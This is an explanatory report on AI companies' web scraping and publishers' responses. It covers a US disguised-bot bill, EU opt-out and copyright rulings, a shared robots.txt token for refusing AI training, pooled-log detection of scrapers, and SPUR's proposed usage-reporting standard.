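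For this to happen, the law has to apply to the scraper's customers. An AI company that orders a crawl probably "causes" it under the burden clause, but one that buys a ready-made collection of articles may not. A vendor could therefore scrape first and look for buyers later. Congress could close this gap by amending the disguise clause to cover anyone who knowingly buys material collected by a disguised bot, though buyers would then have to investigate where their data came from.

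### The bill's prospects

By early December, neither chamber appeared to have held a hearing or a vote on the bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, less than seven weeks after Wicker and Luján introduced their version, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. With so little time, the most likely route would be to attach it to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Wicker chairs the Senate committee responsible for that bill, but no report suggests that he has tried this.

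The proposal has some advantages for a second attempt. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, and Bilirakis chairs the House subcommittee that oversees the FTC. Conan Gallaty of the Tampa Bay Times told AdExchanger that there was "a lot of interest" from both sides, partly because of worries about national security. But the Trump administration has generally resisted stricter rules on AI, and AI companies may start lobbying against the bill if it looks likely to advance.

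If the bill lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, with new bill numbers and committee referrals. They could then define a violation, require bots to name their operators and exempt research without weakening the ban on scrapers that pose as readers.

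## The European Union: opt-out rules and the publishers' requests

No EU law requires every bot to identify itself, and by early December 2026 no EU institution appears to have drafted one. The publishers' push for legislation in Europe was therefore mainly British. Publishers in the EU can already withhold their articles from commercial AI training by publishing a refusal that software can read. They can do this without knowing a bot's name, but to sue, they need to know who ignored the refusal.

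### How a publisher opts out

Under EU law, copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market makes an exception for text and data mining. The directive's definition of mining, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), covers automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Commercial companies can use the exception, but only for material they can lawfully access.

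An owner can opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the right to mine its work. For content on the open web, it must do so in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. An AI company then needs the owner's authorisation to mine the work, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

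These rules give robots.txt more legal weight than it has in the United States, where Judge Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign. In the EU, whether a company's copying is lawful can depend on the file. But robots.txt is a clumsy way to reserve rights, because a site that refuses only GPTBot may not reserve them against other companies' crawlers. Cloudflare's "ai-train=no" signal avoids this problem by naming a use instead of a bot, as does TDMRep, a protocol in which a site sends "tdm-reservation: 1" with its pages.

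### What courts have said about the form

The most important ruling on the form of a reservation of rights concerns a photograph downloaded by LAION, a German non-profit. HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* recounts that LAION compiled a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion images with accompanying text. To check one of Robert Kneschke's pictures for the dataset, it downloaded a preview from a stock photo agency. The agency's website had a ban, written in ordinary prose, on "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", as quoted in CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case*.

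A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the court still thought the agency's ban was probably a valid reservation. The appeal court ruled on 10 December 2025 that the reservation was invalid because it was not machine-readable (Westphal and Preiss, 2025, *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*). LAION could therefore rely on the general mining exception as well.

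The directive leaves room for this disagreement because its preamble counts a website's terms and conditions among the possible machine-readable means. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* cites earlier case law, not about AI training, under which a policy posted online could be enough. The Hamburg ruling is also limited because it concerns a copy LAION made in 2021, when software was much worse at interpreting ordinary sentences. A company whose own language model can summarise a website's terms would find it harder to argue that those terms aren't machine-readable.

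The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were important, according to heise's *AI Training*, and the case has gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court could still decide for LAION on the research exception alone, without settling what form a refusal must take. Meanwhile, a publisher that states its refusal only in prose is taking a risk. Some owners have done so, including the claimant in a case about AI and music that the Munich Regional Court decided on 31 July 2026, which had put its reservation in its website's legal notice, according to the judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2026).

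An earlier Munich judgment, from November 2025, may help publishers that can't identify a scraper. The court held that a language model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it, and that the copy was unlawful. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) adds that judges can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. A newspaper that used this method wouldn't have to show which bot took its article. But the method would work only for articles the model can reproduce, and a model probably can't reproduce most of the news stories it learned from.

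### The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The claim relies on Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, separate from the copyright in each article. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

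Szpunar thought the Court should decline to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He gave provisional views anyway. According to Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), Szpunar considers training on protected works generally lawful under the mining exception unless the owner has opted out.

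Szpunar's views on retrieval matter more for disguised bots. He would let a chatbot repeat the facts in a news story. But the chatbot's provider could infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot evaded a paywall or a bot-blocking measure to fetch the article, or if its answer followed how the article told the story so closely that readers no longer needed the original. He rejected Google's argument that a publisher that leaves an article open to everyone has implicitly licensed it to chatbots.

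If the Court agrees, a publisher will have a strong reason to block bots as well as publish a refusal. If a blocked bot returned disguised as Chrome, the chatbot's provider could then face a claim. The publisher would know whom to sue, because its article would appear in the provider's product. But the publisher would still have to prove that a bot got around the block, which is hard if the disguise worked.

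Like Company itself may gain little, because Szpunar thought its example did not appear to meet his test. The example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool, including its dimensions, that the article never mentioned.

The judges need not follow his advice and have yet to rule. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, and no competition authority has found that they can. This is a serious objection to any opt-out system, because a legal right to refuse Google is of little use to a newspaper that depends on Google for readers.

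### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy has to cover how the provider will detect and respect reservations, including with state-of-the-art technology.

The provider also has to publish a summary of what it trained the model on. In the Commission's template, the provider fills in the names of its crawlers, the period in which they collected data, the type of content they took and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

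The training summary is the closest thing in EU law to the disclosure that publishers want in America and Britain. But it appears only once the model is on the market, possibly months after the crawler has finished, so it doesn't give publishers the chance to refuse a bot when it arrives. It can also leave out small publishers. If a company scraped a million domains, it would have to list 100,000 of them, and a local newspaper might well be among the other 900,000. The Commission recommends that companies answer owners' questions about particular domains, but doesn't require it.

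The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable signals. They also promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers when they collect training data. The code encourages companies that run search engines to make sure that a site doesn't suffer in search results for refusing AI training.

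Signatories to the chapter also promise to publish which crawlers they use and how those crawlers handle robots.txt, and to give owners a way to receive updates automatically. A publisher can use this information to keep its list of refused bots current. The code doesn't specify what information, such as a user-agent string, a bot has to disclose in each request. When the code appeared, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

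The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also bind providers that didn't sign the code, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### Scrapers outside the AI Act

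The AI Act's copyright duties apply to model providers, so a company that scrapes and sells pages without offering a model of its own doesn't have to publish the names of its bots. Copyright law still applies to it. A valid reservation stops the company from relying on the mining exception, at least for copying within the EU, but the publisher has to find the company to enforce the reservation.

The rules have more effect on the scraper's customers. The code covers crawlers that someone else runs on a signatory's behalf, so an AI company that has signed can't avoid its promises by hiring a vendor. For ready-made collections of articles, a late draft of the code would have had signatories make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that gathered them had obeyed robots.txt, but the final version omits this. The training summary has to describe private datasets, though an AI company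 could probably do so without naming the seller's bots.

The code also does not clearly cover retrieval bots, because its promise about robots.txt concerns crawling for training. TollBit found that 15% of these bots' fetches on European sites reached disallowed addresses. A company that builds an answer service on another company's model may not count as a model provider.

### Parliament's call for identifiable crawlers

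Members of the European Parliament asked for a law to fill some of these gaps. Their resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for "an obligation for crawlers to be identifiable to the web operator". AI companies would also have to keep detailed records of their crawling. Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

The request is narrower than the British and American bills in that it covers only crawling for retrieval and similar uses of AI. Parliament thought these needed extra rules because they involve constant crawling in real time, which a summary of training data can't capture. The records could be at least as useful as the identification. A newspaper that suspected a company of using disguised bots could check the company's records against its own log for fetches of the same page at the same second.

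To address the problem of proof, Parliament also proposed that if an AI company failed to meet the new transparency duties, courts would presume it had used the owner's work unless it could show otherwise. An AI company that bought articles from an anonymous vendor and kept no records would be at risk, even if nobody found the vendor. Neither New York's crawler bill nor the House's Stealth Bot Prohibition Act has such a rule. The presumption could be harsh on a small developer that had kept poor records but copied nothing from the newspaper suing it.

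The resolution has no legal force, and in the EU only the European Commission can propose a law of this kind. In its reply, the Commission welcomed the resolution but did not promise to make bots identify themselves. It pointed to the training summaries and the code, and said it would "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help owners get the information they need. It is also preparing a review of the 2019 directive, which gives publishers another chance to ask for an identification rule.

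The Commission is also studying a registry of reservations based on digital fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from the content. A robots.txt file applies only to the publisher's own site, so if a scraper copies an article and sells it, the copy doesn't include the reservation. A fingerprint would match the copy too, so an AI company could check a purchased collection against the registry before training on it. This would help with companies that want to respect reservations, but not with those that don't check.

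### What EU publishers asked for

European publishers spent much of 2026 in disputes where nobody doubted which company was responsible, so a law on bot identification would have added little. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of these disputes. The European Publishers Council was among the groups that complained before the Commission opened an antitrust investigation, in December 2025, into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. In October 2026 the council asked the Commission to halt Meta's new crawling terms before 20 November, arguing that Meta had removed the word "train" from the terms without ruling out AI training. In France, a complaint by an alliance of news publishers helped persuade the competition authority to order Meta to resume negotiations over payment.

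Unidentified bots featured more prominently in the 26 October announcement of a coalition of seven European and Canadian publishers' associations, including the European Publishers Council, the French alliance and News Media Canada. The associations wanted the declaration from the upcoming EU-Canada summit in Montreal to include a "firm commitment" to conditions that support free and independent media.

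Their statement, Business Wire's *Transatlantic Coalition* (2026), complains that "unidentified AI bots and agents" exploit press content on a large scale without permission or payment. It asks for tools to let publishers authorise and monitor the use of their work, and recommends a reporting standard from SPUR, the publishers' coalition on AI licensing. It does not ask for a law requiring bots to identify themselves. Rijo notes that it cites no draft legal text and names no technology company.

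The summit ended on 30 October with the launch of an "Alliance for the Future". In their *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders of Canada and the European Union promised to "safeguard the integrity of the information space", but in a passage about protecting elections and democratic institutions. Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) lists the areas of cooperation, including trade, energy, security and digital technology, but not the news media. The two sides also concluded a digital trade agreement, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) presents as a way to help Canadian businesses sell online in Europe.

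The publishers do not appear to have obtained a promise about AI bots. Even a general pledge to support independent media would have added little, because the EU and Canada had already made such support a focus of their digital partnership the previous December, according to the European Commission's *European Union and Canada strengthen their digital partnership* (2025).

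## Voluntary standards and shared detection, October and November 2026

On 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a shared instruction that websites can use to refuse AI training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes this as a "voluntary effort" that spares site owners from writing separate rules for every company's crawlers. Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the specification, told a mailing list that afternoon that Anthropic "has already started implementing support", according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). Anthropic made no formal announcement that day.

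### One instruction for all AI training

The instruction goes in a site's robots.txt file. Kelley gives this example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A group of rules in robots.txt normally starts with the name of a bot. Kelley's groups start instead with the name of a use, which he calls a "policy token". In the example, the site refuses training on everything except its press kit.

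Cloudflare's "ai-train=no" signal already expressed much the same refusal, but it uses a new kind of line, and Google's software discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Kelley's version uses only the kinds of line that robots.txt already has. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, considers this its main advantage, because many existing crawlers could read it sooner.

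No existing robots.txt file contains the new group, so every publisher has to add it. Refusing all bots with an asterisk does not count, and neither does refusing 20 AI crawlers by name. Cloudflare, which writes robots.txt files for millions of domains, could spread the token quickly.

The token covers what a company does with a page after fetching it. A training crawler that honours the token will still request the page, so the publisher saves no bandwidth. CNA's headline *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) is therefore misleading. A publisher that wants to keep a crawler out still has to refuse it by name or block it.

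The companies also plan to apply the token differently:

| Company | Start | Effect of the shared refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Refuses training; a separate setting covers AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training and use in the Gemini app's web-based answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training; existing rules for its bots still apply |
| Anthropic | No date | No details beyond Kelley's draft |

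*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that Google will treat the shared refusal as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. Google-Extended also controls "grounding", in which a model draws on web pages while it answers, so a newspaper that refuses training will also disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini app. It could stay in them by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but Google could then presumably train on its articles.

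Microsoft will let publishers decide separately whether to allow AI training, citation by its assistant Copilot, and use in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. A newspaper could let Copilot cite its articles while refusing training, the grounding service, or both. Refusing the grounding service gives the newspaper some say over who else receives its text.

The change could cause problems for publishers that now use the older page tags NoArchive and NoCache to refuse Microsoft's AI products. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as refusals on 1 March 2027. Before then, it will ignore them across a whole site once it finds a new preference anywhere on that site. A newspaper that adds the shared token first might therefore open its pages to AI answers by accident. From 15 December, Microsoft will offer affected sites a temporary setting that expires on 30 September 2027, according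 to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

OpenAI has not explained which rule it will follow if a site uses the token to refuse training but allows GPTBot. Its announcement also doesn't mention articles that OpenAI gets from other companies. If OpenAI bought text from a scraping vendor, it would have to look up each site's preferences or rely on the vendor to have done so.

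### The standard the companies did not wait for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the robots.txt standard, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. Cooper writes that the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models helped prompt this work. The group has adopted two drafts. One defines the uses that a site can allow or refuse, and the other explains how to express those choices in robots.txt.

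Adoption means that the group broadly agrees to work on a draft, not that it agrees on the wording. The August version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which contains the definitions, warns that none of its text represents a consensus. According to Cooper, the group has nearly settled what "AI training" means and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search". It is still arguing about the use of pages in AI answers.

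Kelley's proposal uses the group's definition of training, but the group has not adopted it. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 of these a year. Cooper thinks its status may not matter. If the largest companies honour the token and enough sites add it, the token could become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides.

She is more critical of what the companies left out. Google and Microsoft, which have almost the entire web search market, could have supported a matching token for search, so that a site could state explicitly that it accepted search but refused training. The companies also left out AI answers, where publishers have more to lose. TollBit counted fewer training crawls later in 2025 and more activity from retrieval bots, so the pledge gives publishers more control over training just as training crawls were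 declining.

The main publishers' associations do not seem to have responded publicly to the pledge. Google told Schwartz that it had acted on feedback from publishers, civil society and regulators. OpenAI published another post the same day, titled "Fair use benefits everyone", so it was evidently not conceding that it needs permission to train on articles.

Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the IETF's work on Techdirt in June, arguing that some companies were trying to build their business models into internet standards in ways that hurt journalists, researchers and archives that crawl the web. This objection is weaker against Kelley's token than against a rule on access, because the token blocks nobody and does not apply to a reporter's scraper that has nothing to do with training.

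The American and British bills would require a crawler to name itself and state its purpose, but a crawler can honour the token without doing either. The publisher also cannot check from its own log whether the company kept its promise. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) makes a similar point about publishers' dependence on the companies.

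The token does make a bot's name less important, though, because a publisher can use it to address a refusal to every company that trains models, including those whose bots it has never heard of. In the EU, such a refusal may have legal effect even on a company that never promised to obey it. The publisher would still have to discover that a disguised scraper had taken its articles, and then find the operator.

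### Pooling logs to find hidden scrapers

In October NLA Media Access, a British organisation that licenses newspaper and magazine content, launched a free service to help publishers detect AI scraping. Brooker (2026) reports in *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue* that the Collective Intelligence Advisory Service analyses website data from participating publishers for signs of unauthorised scraping. When it identifies the organisation responsible, the publishers can offer a licence or take legal action with NLA's support.

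NLA's chief executive, Henry Jones, compares this to the publishers' joint resistance to Meta's scraping clause, after which Meta delayed the change and promised to consult. He argues that a company might get away with scraping one publisher, but that NLA would be in a strong position to pursue a company that scraped 14,000 titles. He does not claim that all these titles are supplying data.

Combined logs can expose a scraper that seems harmless to each site it visits. Suppose 50 newspapers pool their logs for one hour, and an analyst looks at three IP addresses. The numbers here are invented:

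| Who is using the address | Articles requested from one newspaper | Articles requested from all 50 | Newspapers visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large office | 60 | 72 | 4 |
| One reader at home | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| A scraper posing as Chrome | 3 | 150 | 50 |

The newspaper in the second column would suspect the office, if anyone, because the scraper requested the fewest articles from it. The order is reversed in the pooled logs, where the scraper's address requested an article every 24 seconds, on average, from newspapers all over the country, which hardly any person would do.

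A more careful operator would use residential proxies to send each of the 150 requests through a different household. Each address would then appear only once, even in the pooled logs, so the analyst could not find the scraper by counting requests per address and would have to look for other things the visits had in common. If the scraper visited the newspapers in turn, each newspaper would get a visit every 20 minutes, which would not stand out. In the pooled logs, the analyst would see 150 visits exactly 24 seconds apart, perhaps all with the same version of Chrome and the same false claim to have come from a Google search. TollBit found false claims of this kind in its tests of scraping services.

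The operator could respond by adding random delays and varying the browser details. The analyst would then need more data to find the pattern, so it helps to bring in as many publishers as possible. Cloudflare also has data from many sites because it handles their traffic, but NLA can combine data from publishers that use different network companies. NLA looks for somebody to license or sue, while Cloudflare mainly decides whether to admit the visitor.

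### How the analysis could go wrong

The first risk is mistaking people for a bot. Mobile networks and universities often put thousands of users behind one address, and together those users might well read dozens of newspapers in an hour. Even a small error rate matters because readers far outnumber scrapers. Suppose the pooled logs contain a million addresses used by people and 1,000 used by scrapers, and a test catches 90% of the scraper addresses but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag 900 addresses used by scrapers and 1,000 used by people, so more than half of the flagged addresses would be errors.

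The visitor may also be a bot with a good reason to read many newspapers, such as a press-monitoring service that finds articles about its clients. NLA licenses such services and should be able to recognise its customers, but it may know less about a small research project or a foreign archive.

Grouping visits can also cause errors. A proxy company may send a scraper, an advertising checker and a price-comparison service through the same household's internet connection while someone there is reading the news. If the analyst treats everything from that address as one visitor, the scraper will seem to have taken articles it never requested.

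The hardest step is connecting the scraper with a company. Pooled logs may show that one operator was behind thousands of visits, but the IP addresses lead to households or a proxy company. Publishers could look for their articles in an AI product's answers soon after the visits, but the product might have got the same text elsewhere, especially if a news agency supplied it to many newspapers. A scraping vendor may also have dozens of customers. A publisher relying on this evidence could easily invoice the wrong company.

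The right response therefore depends on how strong the evidence is. A statistical pattern is enough to justify a closer look or a polite letter. A court would want stronger evidence, such as a vendor's records or a test article that only the scraper could have seen. Publishers also have to handle the logs carefully, because an IP address can be personal data under British law, and the pooled records could show which newspapers a household reads.

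The service deals mainly with identity, which the shared token does not cover. It does not rely on operators' honesty, but it gives publishers much less information about purpose. Visits to supply a chatbot, a training set or an advertising database would look alike in the logs. The bills would require operators to state their purpose, and the pooled evidence could help a regulator find those that didn't.

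### SPUR and reports on how articles are used

Publishers have also begun to write standards of their own. In October, the European and Canadian publishers recommended the reporting standard of a coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, reports that the Mail's owner, DMGT, joined SPUR's board in November. The other board members are the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, Telegraph Media Group, the BBC, Sky News, Mediahuis and the Associated Press. Four of the eight newspapers whose leaders wrote to Andy Burnham are therefore represented on the board, directly or through their owners, and their publishers are pursuing a standard and a law at the same time.

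SPUR proposes what Rijo calls a telemetry standard, a common way for AI companies to report how their products use publishers' content. A publisher's own log records one fetch whether the article is used in one answer or 5,000. The AI company could report the number of answers, which would matter if the publisher charged for each one.

Such reports would go further than the declarations of purpose in the bills, by showing publishers what an operator actually did with an article and not only what it proposed to do. A shared format could also make it easier to compare other companies' figures with those that Britain's competition authority requires from Google.

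The reports would not help identify disguised bots, because only companies that admit to using the articles would send them. Publishers would also have to trust each company's own count unless they had a right to audit it. They could require both reports and audits in their licences, which would bind the companies that pay. A company that had bought the same articles from a scraper would be unlikely to take part, because it would have to report unlicensed uses.
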